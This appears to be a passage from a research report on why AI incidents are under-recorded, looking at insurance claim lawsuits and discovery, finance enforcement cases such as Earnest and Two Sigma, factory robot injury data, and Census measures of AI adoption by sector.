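Reporters often rely on leaked documents and willing sources, but people who sue can use discovery, the stage of a case in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The Minnesota court's March 2026 order shows how much discovery can cover.

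| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for claims from skilled nursing facilities | Policies for types of facility where it does not use nH Predict |
| Documents on nH Predict's purpose, design and use | The tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Projected savings on care after hospital stays from buying naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
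| Performance and disciplinary records of staff who recommend this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Records of how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

Some commentators have worried that companies would use trade secrecy to keep their AI out of discovery. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) examines this question for housing discrimination cases. In *Lokken*, the court protected the source code because it was not persuaded that the code was relevant to a breach of contract, rather than to protect trade secrets. But outside experts will find it harder to test the tool without its data and rules.

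The Humana case could produce more useful numbers. One or both sides plan to investigate, among other things, how many claims naviHealth and Humana processed using nH Predict and how many denials followed. The number of claims would measure exposure, and the number of denials would set an upper limit on wrongful denials. If independent doctors then reviewed a random sample of the denials, including those nobody appealed, they could estimate the error rate, which the appeals leave very uncertain.

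The public may never see most of this evidence. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and Humana had handed over 14 batches of documents by July 2026, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026). Much of this material probably contains medical records or confidential business information, so outsiders usually have to rely on what the parties quote in public filings. A settlement could end a case before the parties quote the most revealing documents.

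### One lawsuit, thousands of people

All four cases are proposed class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reported that *Lokken* could cover thousands of people in 21 states. Humana says the nationwide class proposed in its case probably includes millions. A database that counts each lawsuit as one incident gives these cases the same weight as one lawyer's brief with an invented citation.

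Counting every member of the class would instead overstate the number of people denied care. For the contract claims, the proposed Humana class includes everyone who bought one of its Medicare Advantage plans, even if they never asked it to pay for care. Their alleged loss is the part of their premium that paid for an individual assessment. In *Lokken*, the *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes a similar "price premium" as one measure of damages. A safety tester would want to count people who overpaid for a plan separately from people who lost a place in a nursing home, though both suffered a loss.

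The size of a class also depends on whether a judge finds the members' cases similar enough to try together. In April 2026 a federal appeals court voted 10–7 to undo a class covering the owners of about 90,000 cars, who had challenged how State Farm valued vehicles it wrote off. The court held that State Farm had a right to show it had paid individual customers a fair price, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). The same appeals court oversees the court hearing the Humana case.

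A month earlier, a judge in the Minnesota district where *Lokken* is pending refused to certify a class against another UnitedHealth company because the patients had no reliable way to identify who belonged to the class (Bloomberg Law, *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage*, 2026). Humana and Cigna argue that their customers' circumstances differ too much for a single trial. If they succeed, the Humana case will cover only its five named plaintiffs and the Cigna case only its two, however many people the software affected.

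Courts sometimes count individual violations. A New Mexico court found in 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law more than 43 million times, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). An incident database could similarly have separate fields for an insurance lawsuit's named plaintiffs, its proposed class and, if discovery ever reveals it, the number of requests the insurer wrongly refused.

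## Why do banks and investment firms report so few AI failures?

Most financial firms use AI, but public records describe few failures. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 firms said they used AI in a survey published by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of firms in its international survey were adopting AI. Yet the AI Incident Database has only seven labelled incidents in finance and insurance combined, and Atherton's roundups for February to July 2026 add one clear failure of a financial tool, a trading bot.

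### What companies tell investors

Oxford Economics searched recent filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for signs of AI failures in American finance for its report *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026). It found no explicit reference to an AI incident, according to HCLTech, its technology company partner in the study. The filings mentioned AI risks more often than before, but in general terms.

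HCLTech sells technology services to banks, so it may gain if they worry more about AI. Other researchers could check the search result, so this is little reason to doubt it. The study's conclusion that disclosure lags behind a growing risk deserves more caution, because filings that mention no incidents can't show how many there were to disclose.

We would also expect to see no reported failures even if financial firms had a fair number of them. A mistake that costs a large bank $5 million may not matter enough to investors for the bank to have to disclose it. If financial companies had 40 AI incidents and reported them at the 1.7% rate that Allmendinger and colleagues found, mostly among technology companies, there would be about a 50% chance that none were reported.

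Reports of the best-documented failures come instead from regulators and prosecutors. The table also includes a fraud from Atherton's summer entries, because counts of AI incidents in finance often include fraudsters' use of AI.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Money | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest, 2025 | Used student loan models that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants | $2.5 million payment | State consumer protection law, federal law on equal credit |
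| Two Sigma, 2025 | Left known weaknesses in its investment models for over four years | $90 million penalty, $165 million repaid | Investment Advisers Act, whistleblower rule |
| Delphia, 2024 | Advertised AI it did not have | $225,000 penalty | Investment Advisers Act |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Made false claims about its AI | $175,000 penalty | Investment Advisers Act |
| Ontario crypto scam, added in 2026 | Used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister to deceive a pensioner | Nearly $1 million lost | Ordinary fraud law |

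Earnest denies the allegations against it. The other three companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### Credit: Earnest

Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans in the United States. Its software scored each applicant and used the score to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until September 2017, the score for refinancing depended partly on how often former students of the applicant's college had defaulted on their loans. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* with which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled the case, this practice was more likely to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants.

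The settlement came in July 2025, nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate. Applicants had little chance of discovering the problem. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse a loan, but Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a menu that sometimes left out factors related to education. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When the model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the loan had been refused, without being able to see how the software had reached the decision.

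The attorney general also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups than for others. Until 2018, staff could override the software's recommendations, for example to give someone at a top law firm a better rate. Earnest then designed the model for its new student loans at least partly to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. Any inconsistency or bias in those decisions could have passed into the new model.

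How much of this was an AI failure is debatable. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents the case as one about AI, and the settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated loan decisions. But people chose the factors and weights in the original refinancing model by hand. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, which takes only a simple rule. A database with a narrower definition of AI might leave out the best-documented parts of the case.

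Whether cases of this kind become public also depends on who is enforcing the law. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as the latest in a series of state actions after the federal government scaled back enforcement. A borrower in a less active state could have the same problem with a lender and never find out.

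### Investment models: Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, uses computer models to make investment decisions for its clients. By March 2019, its employees had recognised weaknesses in some models that could reduce clients' returns, but the SEC (2025) found that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

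Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts while the SEC was investigating. The $90 million penalty also covers a breach of the whistleblower protection rule, so it is a poor measure of the damage from the models.

Investors would have struggled to spot the problem in their returns. Two Sigma managed more than $60 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), so the repayment was less than 0.3% of that. The affected funds may have lost a larger share, but even a loss of 2% or 3% over several years can look like bad luck or an ordinary misjudgement of the market.

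The SEC's announcement refers to "investment models" and never calls them AI. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025) calls them algorithmic trading models. Whether the case belongs in an incident database therefore depends on the definition of AI, as it does for Cigna's claims software. Testing the models before use might have revealed their original weaknesses, but it could not have stopped an employee from changing them later. To prevent that, Two Sigma needed to control who could alter a model and retest the model after each change.

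### False claims: Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to do well. According to the SEC (2024), it did not have the technology to do this. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its forecasts as the work of expert AI. The SEC found that both firms had broken its Marketing Rule, which bars investment advisers from making untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. Some of the charges against Global Predictions, such as falsely claiming to offer a tax-saving service, did not involve AI.

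The SEC calls such claims "AI washing". They can harm clients who choose an adviser because of its supposed technology, but they are misconduct by the firm rather than AI failures. The system Delphia advertised did not exist, so it could not have made a bad prediction, and testing a model would not have prevented the advertisements.

Counting the two false-claims cases as AI failures would double finance's total in the table from two enforcement actions to four, even though they account for only $400,000 of the $92.9 million that the four companies agreed to pay in settlements and penalties. It would also make comparisons with other sectors less reliable, because investment advisers face a specific rule on advertising and a regulator that enforces it. And a surge of excitement about AI could lead to more false claims, and so more "incidents", even if firms used no more AI than before.

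Some false claims point to a possible safety problem. The Texas case against Pieces Technologies concerned the error rate of software that hospitals were using, so there was a real product to test. It would make sense to record false claims separately and note whether the advertised system existed.

### Fraud by outsiders

The Ontario scam and cloned-voice calls to bank customers involve a failure of a financial firm's own AI only if the firm used AI to screen the payment and it missed the fraud. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of financial firms had at least piloted AI to detect fraud, but the customer usually knows only that the money is gone. Researchers would need to know whether AI screened the payment, and with what result, to count these failures, and the bank has little reason to publish that information.

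Financial firms expect the problem to grow. In the British survey, 57% saw a high or severe current risk that criminals will exploit AI-related cyber threats on a large scale, and 80% saw that level of risk over the next one to three years. More fraud will add to the finance totals in databases that sort incidents by the kind of loss, even if banks' own systems improve.

### Do financial firms check AI more carefully?

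Financial firms may have few failures to report because they catch problems early. Supervisors have long expected banks to validate their models, and none of the four companies in the enforcement cases is a bank. Both facts fit this explanation, but four cases are too few to support it on their own.

The survey evidence is mixed. Among the 105 British firms that answered the full set of questions, 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported each of ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. A policy also doesn't guarantee that checks happen. Earnest required written certification to its compliance officer that any new lending criterion met its fair lending policy, but the attorney general alleges that no employee ever sent one.

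Many firms also rely on tests done by someone else. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms considered highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. A faulty update from one supplier could affect several banks at once, and perhaps none of them could find the cause.

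Firms do not seem confident that they have AI under control. In the Cambridge survey, 70% named invented or unreliable output among the main risks. *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a separate Bank of England survey found a significant rise in firms naming AI as the hardest risk to manage. These answers measure worry, not failures, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that validation has largely solved the problem.

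There is better evidence that firms limit what AI can do by itself. The British survey found that 80% of the firms that completed it had deployed AI agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

| What firms let AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Take actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for some steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

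At most 9% of respondents expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网. If an agent misreads a company's accounts and an analyst catches the mistake before anyone invests, there is usually no loss and no incident to record.

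Limited autonomy can explain why newer AI has caused few recorded failures, but it is a weaker explanation for the small number of credit cases. Lenders have used automated scoring for years, and Earnest's software could reject people before they had submitted a full application. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of firms had at least piloted AI for modelling credit risk.

Some AI failures may also look like ordinary software faults. Software engineering is the financial industry's most mature use of AI, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now writes code too fast for proper manual review. If faulty AI-written code takes a bank's payment app offline, customers will just see an outage. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude it, even if the bank traced the fault to AI.

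### Private losses and confidentiality

A bank that overcharges customers because of a software error can refund them without an announcement, and an investment firm that trades with its own money can take the loss. Two Sigma repaid a large sum before regulators took public action, but it did so during an SEC investigation, so we can't infer from it how often firms settle such matters on their own.

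Firms may not know how much AI errors cost them. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of the large ones, found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. If a bank can't tell how much an AI system earns, it will probably struggle to separate the cost of the system's mistakes from other losses. Banks record operational losses internally, but when a payment goes to the wrong account, they don't have to record which software chose the account.

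In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) propose adding this kind of detail. Under the framework they developed for the Oxford Economics study, a firm would record what went wrong, the cause, the direct and indirect costs, the type of AI and the part of the business that used it. They have not yet tested the framework with people in the industry. It would help firms learn from their own failures, but the public would benefit only if firms also shared the results.

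Firms have good commercial reasons to keep some information about AI failures secret, since a detailed account of a trading model's failure could help competitors. Two Sigma went further by requiring departing employees to state in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC found that this could expose whistleblowers and cost them payments they were due after leaving. This is direct evidence of discouraging people from reporting problems, but only at one firm. Bank supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so they may know of other failures that never become public.

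Uncertainty about who is responsible could make reporting even less likely. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers agreed. Firms and suppliers more often preferred to decide case by case. When software that a bank bought from a supplier fails, each may expect the other to report it.

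### Harm spread over many applicants

Unfair lending can affect many people without any of them having clear evidence of it. Suppose 10,000 equally creditworthy people apply for loans, half from each of two groups. A model approves 60% of the first group and 55% of the second. The second group gets 250 fewer loans, but none of its 2,250 refused applicants can tell whether they would have been approved if the model had treated both groups equally.

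The lender could find the problem easily. With 5,000 people in each group, a gap of five percentage points would almost never arise by chance. A journalist who persuaded 100 people from each group to share their results would learn much less, because chance often produces a gap of that size in such a small sample. As in the State Farm case, the company holds most of the evidence.

The Earnest case fits this pattern because the attorney general relied on the company's policies, models and internal messages. But even a disparity that a regulator has measured may fall outside the AI Incident Database's scope. The settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models every year for unfair outcomes and to keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision and any record of missed payments. Similar records from a random sample of lenders would show whether Earnest was unusual.

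In lending, the best-supported explanation for the low count is that harm is spread thinly across many people. Private losses and confidentiality are more plausible explanations for investment firms, although most of the evidence comes from Two Sigma. Limits on autonomy probably explain much of the lack of reported failures involving newer AI agents. The idea that financial firms validate their AI better has the least support, because so many of them lack regular monitoring and rely on their suppliers' assurances.

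Recorded failures may become more common as firms use AI to deal with customers directly. In the British survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and the share would rise to 34% if firms carry out their plans. A borrower can't see how a credit model scored her, but if a bank's chatbot tells her the wrong repayment date and she pays a late fee, she can save the conversation and complain.

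## Why are AI accidents in factories rarely recorded?

Factories do report accidents. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 808 claims from manufacturing in that one state, while the AI Incident Database (AIID) labels only three incidents as manufacturing. The difference is partly because most factory robots have not used AI. When AI fails in a factory, it often spoils products or stops machines, and records of those events rarely mention software.

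| Use of AI | What a failure looks like | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection: checks photographs of parts for defects | The factory ships a faulty product | Returns, warranty costs, recalls |
| Predictive maintenance: estimates from heat or vibration when a machine will break | A machine breaks without warning and the line stops | Maintenance logs, lost output |
| Planning: forecasts demand and schedules production | The factory makes too much or too little | Unsold stock, late deliveries |
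| Robot guidance: finds parts with a camera and steers the robot to them | The robot drops a part or strikes a worker | Scrap counts, injury reports |

Of the ways factories use AI, only robot guidance is likely to injure someone immediately. A stopped production line can cost a company a lot of money, but people outside the company rarely hear about it.

### Robots that follow a fixed program

Many industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. A welding arm may go to the same points on every car door, even if someone is standing in the way.

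The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a typical case from March 2018. A 63-year-old worker entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the robots to check that the problem was gone. The worker watched two cycles and, during the third, stepped into the area of one robot, which came down on the worker's head. Nothing in the account suggests the robot did anything unusual.

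*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports a similar accident in September 2026 at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. A robotic machine developed a fault during a pallet-loading test. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave, but did not notice that a contractor's employee was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The machine restarted and crushed him, and he died four days later. Police and the labour ministry are investigating whether the company took proper safety measures. The report does not mention AI.

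*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths, 32 of them in manufacturing. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

US employers must also report injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Mobile robots are more likely to use AI, because they may have to find their way around people and obstacles, but some just follow a marked route.

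Many of the Ohio claims had little to do with how a robot moved. Of the 1,076 claims across all sectors, 222 were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 114 were for falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power at the time.

### The Tesla and Fanuc lawsuit

In July 2023, Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, was helping an engineer take apart a Fanuc robot. Rohrlich (2025) reported in *The Independent* that Tesla had moved the robot from its usual place on the Model 3 production line. Hinterdobler alleges that the arm suddenly released and knocked him unconscious while the engineer was trying to remove a motor from the base. He is suing Tesla and Fanuc for $51 million.

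Manufacturing Dive's account of the complaint does not mention AI or show that AI was at fault. The complaint compares the force of the blow to that of a counterbalance weighing about 8,000 pounds. An arm under that kind of load could swing without any instruction from a computer when someone removes the motor holding it in place. Rohrlich's article calls the robot "out-of-control", but this does not necessarily mean that the software failed.

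Tesla has asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that workers' compensation is the only remedy California law allows Hinterdobler against his employer. Workers' compensation generally covers an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages without proof that anyone was at fault. The employee doesn't have to sue, but nobody has to establish why a robot moved either. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences.

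Patients suing UnitedHealth could make the company hand over documents about its algorithm. Few injured factory workers can get documents from their employer this way, though they may be able to sue the robot's manufacturer, as Hinterdobler has. He says Tesla probably has video of the accident but has not let him see it, despite several requests.

### A crack that the camera misses

A missed defect is even harder to trace. For example, a factory might make a million brake parts a year, 1,000 of them cracked. Human inspectors used to find 80% of the cracked parts and miss 200. The factory then installs an AI system that checks photographs of every part. It finds 98% and misses 20.

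One of those 20 parts goes into a car. Two years later the brakes start to grind, and a dealer replaces the part under warranty and records that it was cracked. Other cars have the same problem and one of them crashes, so the carmaker traces the parts to a single batch and recalls every car that might contain a part from that batch. In the recall notice, the carmaker would probably attribute the crack to the casting process, correctly, and not mention the camera that failed to catch it. It would record the cost with its other warranty and recall costs. If an incident database included the crash at all, it might well list it under transport.

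To connect the crash to AI, the factory would need to have kept the photograph of the part, the AI system's score and the software version. Even then, the AIID would count the crash only if it probably would not have happened without AI. The crash would count if a change in the lighting made the system miss a crack that a human inspector would have seen, but not if the crack was so faint that the inspector would have missed it too.

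The AI system in this example reduced missed cracks by 90%, from 200 with human inspectors to 20. A database that recorded only the AI system's misses would show AI incidents appearing at the factory just as its products became safer.

### Low exposure, safeguards or missing attribution?

Low exposure to AI is the best-supported explanation for why so few AI injuries are recorded. Sanders and colleagues found only about ten robot accidents of any kind a year in the US severe injury reports. If one in ten involved AI, there would be about one AI accident a year. The reports leave out some states, and the researchers may have missed cases, but the real number would have to be many times higher for AI to be severely injuring large numbers of factory workers unnoticed.

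These figures end in 2022, so we can't learn much from them about the newest machines. The number of industrial robots in US factories grew by 10% that year, according to *Robotics in the Workplace*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that figure does not show how many of them used AI.

Low exposure is a weaker explanation for the lack of recorded defects. One inspection system can check thousands of parts in a shift, so even a few factories could give AI millions of chances to miss a defect.

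Physical safeguards probably prevent some injuries. A robot may stand in a cage that stops it when someone opens the gate, or behind a light curtain that stops it when someone breaks a beam. Workers can press an emergency stop button, and they are supposed to lock the power off before going inside so that nobody can restart the robot. These measures work whether the robot follows a fixed program or an AI system. If AI misjudges a part's position, an arm in a cage with nobody inside may ruin the part but can't hit anyone, and the error usually wouldn't count as a near miss in the AIID.

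It is hard to measure how much safeguards help. Manufacturing claims in Ohio fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed. But they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies. Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs over those two decades, and the pandemic disrupted factories in 2020. Most very large employers insure themselves, so their claims are missing from the data.

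The claims are also not enough to judge how well cages work. Of the 1,076 claims, at least 336 involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved one with a cage, but the other 590 descriptions did not give enough detail to tell. Even if every description were complete, we would still need to know how many of Ohio's robots had cages.

Safeguards are weakest during maintenance, when someone has to enter the robot's cage, so AI could cause injuries indirectly. A vision system that makes a robot drop parts will cause more jams, and a worker may have to enter the cage to clear each one. If the robot then restarts and crushes the worker, whoever writes the report will probably call it a maintenance accident and leave out the vision system.

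Factory records of every kind can fail to show whether AI was involved in an accident. The official injury codes that Layne used had no separate category for robots or AI, so he searched the descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot" and "autonomous". He thinks this search missed some cases. Investigators in Washington state also use keyword searches, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

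The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes searchable accident records. In OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot", each entry has a date, an industry code, a short description and a mark for fatal accidents, but no field for AI. One of the results is a death from natural causes. Another is the death of a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024, recorded under the industry code for landscape architecture.

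Factory accidents can also be recorded under the wrong sector. In Ohio, 98 of the robot claims came from temporary workers who were injured in manufacturing settings but employed by staffing agencies, which are classified as services. Counting these claims under manufacturing raises its share of all robot claims from 75% to 84%.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. This would help investigators find out whether the robot could have been using AI, although two robots of the same model may run different software. It would not help with missed defects, where missing attribution is the most convincing explanation for why so few are recorded. Injury records at least give an upper limit on how many workers AI could have hurt, but we have no similar limit for defects.

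### Learning-based and humanoid robots

Some newer robots learn how to move from examples or practice, so engineers can't check every movement in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, gives the example of a robot that reaches for the place where an object used to be. The survey also warns that success at a task does not prove a robot is safe. A robot that has packed thousands of boxes correctly could still hit the first person who leans across its path.

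Engineers can limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on what the robot has learned. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that has to slow down in a set zone, so that a collision would stay within an energy limit for each part of a person's body. The limit is 0.49 joules for a hand, about the energy of a 100-gram weight dropped from half a metre, and 1.6 joules for the torso. The end of the robot's arm stays more than 0.9 metres above the floor, so it is unlikely to hit anyone's legs. The researchers calculated that the robot would stay within the limits in the collisions they considered reasonably foreseeable.

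The robot also has a separate safety monitor, which needs training too. If a robot slows down only when a trained monitor detects someone, the safeguard can fail in the same ways as other AI. An injury that resulted from a missed detection would clearly be an AI incident, unlike most of the accidents in the Ohio claims.

Humanoid robots weaken two of the older safeguards. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that they are starting to work outside cages. Emergency stops are also less reliable, because a robot on two legs may fall on the person next to it when someone cuts its power, while an arm bolted to the floor usually stays upright.

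*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a 2025 edition, but the specification for robots that share a workspace with people dates from 2016. The review covers engineering methods and standards, so it doesn't show how often humanoids injure workers.

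As learning-based robots replace older ones, more factory accidents will probably qualify as AI incidents, even if injuries become no more common. But they will still enter the databases only if someone checks what software the robot was running.

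## Do recorded incidents follow adoption?

If all uses of AI were equally risky and equally visible, sectors that use more AI would have more recorded incidents. The older sector labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID) roughly fit this pattern once we allow for sector size, but the newest entries include far more legal cases than adoption can explain.

### How many firms use AI?

The main US source on AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts the rate in early May 2026 at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and 19.8% for all firms. By July, the rate was 36.0% in finance and insurance and 37.6% in professional services, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges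 Ranking*, which cites an analysis by the office company WeWork.

Healthcare's rate of AI use is close to the average. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census data, shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance firms used AI in early October, against 24.6% of all firms. In the two weeks to 1 November, the rates were 25.3% and 25.0%. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

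AI adoption in manufacturing is well below average. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports a rate of roughly 12% from a special Census survey last winter, compared with 20% in health care.

Law firms do not have their own rate, because the Census Bureau groups them with accountants, engineers, advertising agencies and computer services companies. The survey has separate figures for insurers, but the rates used here combine insurers with banks, as the AIID's sector labels do.

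Surveys of workers give higher figures. The Real-Time Population Survey asks American adults under 65 whether they use generative AI for their job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of workers said yes in May 2026. The payments company Ramp measures the share of its business customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives adoption rates for firms and workers in some sectors, and *AI導入潮席捲美國各產業 科技媒體領先金融製造緊追* (葉, 2026) reports Ramp's rates by sector.

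| Sector | Firms using AI, end of 2025 (Census) | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 | Ramp customers paying for AI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, including law | 33% | 62% | Not listed |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% | 73% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21% | Below 62% | 43% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | About 40% | 60% |
| All sectors | 18% | 41% | Over 50% |

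The 40% for manufacturing workers comes from Allen's growth figures. A rise of 14.5 percentage points, or 58%, implies that the share went from 25% to about 40%.

Finance is near the top on every measure, but health care is ahead of manufacturing in the Census survey and behind it in Ramp's data. Ramp's index covers only its own customers, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that it also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. A hospital that uses a sepsis alert built into its records system, for example, may never pay an AI company directly. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns against averaging such figures because they describe different groups of businesses.

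Measured adoption depends heavily on which firms are surveyed. In the Bank of England's survey of 196 financial firms, 86% used AI, more than twice the US Census rate for finance and insurance. The Census survey includes very small businesses, such as insurance agencies with two employees, which the Bank's survey of regulated firms is less likely to reach.

### Two changes to the Census question

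Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as drafting emails or screening job applicants.

Reported AI adoption rose sharply when the Census Bureau changed its question. According to Allen, the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies an increase from about 5% to 12%. The rate in professional services rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. Anyone who compared incidents with adoption before and after the change would wrongly conclude that AI use in factories had more than doubled in a few weeks. The new figures are probably more accurate. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* had argued that the old question produced implausibly low ones.

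The survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The question also has new examples, including computer vision for quality control. That example could raise manufacturing's reported adoption rate if it leads factory managers to count their inspection cameras.

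Health care's rate fell from 27.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.6% in the first with the new wording. The change in wording may not explain the drop, because the two surveys went to different businesses. The Census Bureau surveys each group every 12 weeks, so the group with the 24.6% rate should be the one that had a rate of 23.5% in July. Sector rates also have standard errors of about 1 to 3 percentage points, according to EIG, a US think tank, so health care's lead over the average in any single survey could be due to chance.

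### Why the share of firms is a poor measure of exposure

The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how often AI could cause harm, partly because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital chain. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that about 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey, though that still yielded about 117,000 responses.

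According to the paper, 57% of firms that used AI used it in no more than three business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. A factory that uses AI only to write advertisements still counts as an adopter, so manufacturing's 12% probably overstates the share of factories where AI could injure someone or spoil a product.

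Surveys of firms also miss some AI use. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues found that some workers use AI even though their employer hasn't formally adopted it. For example, a lawyer can file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented even if the firm has never bought an AI product.

A better measure would start with tasks. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, then which of those they used generative AI for. They pooled four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

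| Occupation or task | Share of workers using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers, for any part of the job | 79.7% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses, for any part of the job | 10.4% |
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Preparing research reports | 60.7% |
| Measuring patients' physical attributes | 0% |
| Collecting biological specimens from patients | 0% |

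An adoption rate for the whole healthcare sector combines billing offices that use AI with hands-on care, much of which uses almost none. The worker survey covers only the generative AI that people know they are using, so it would miss most sepsis alerts and factory inspection systems.

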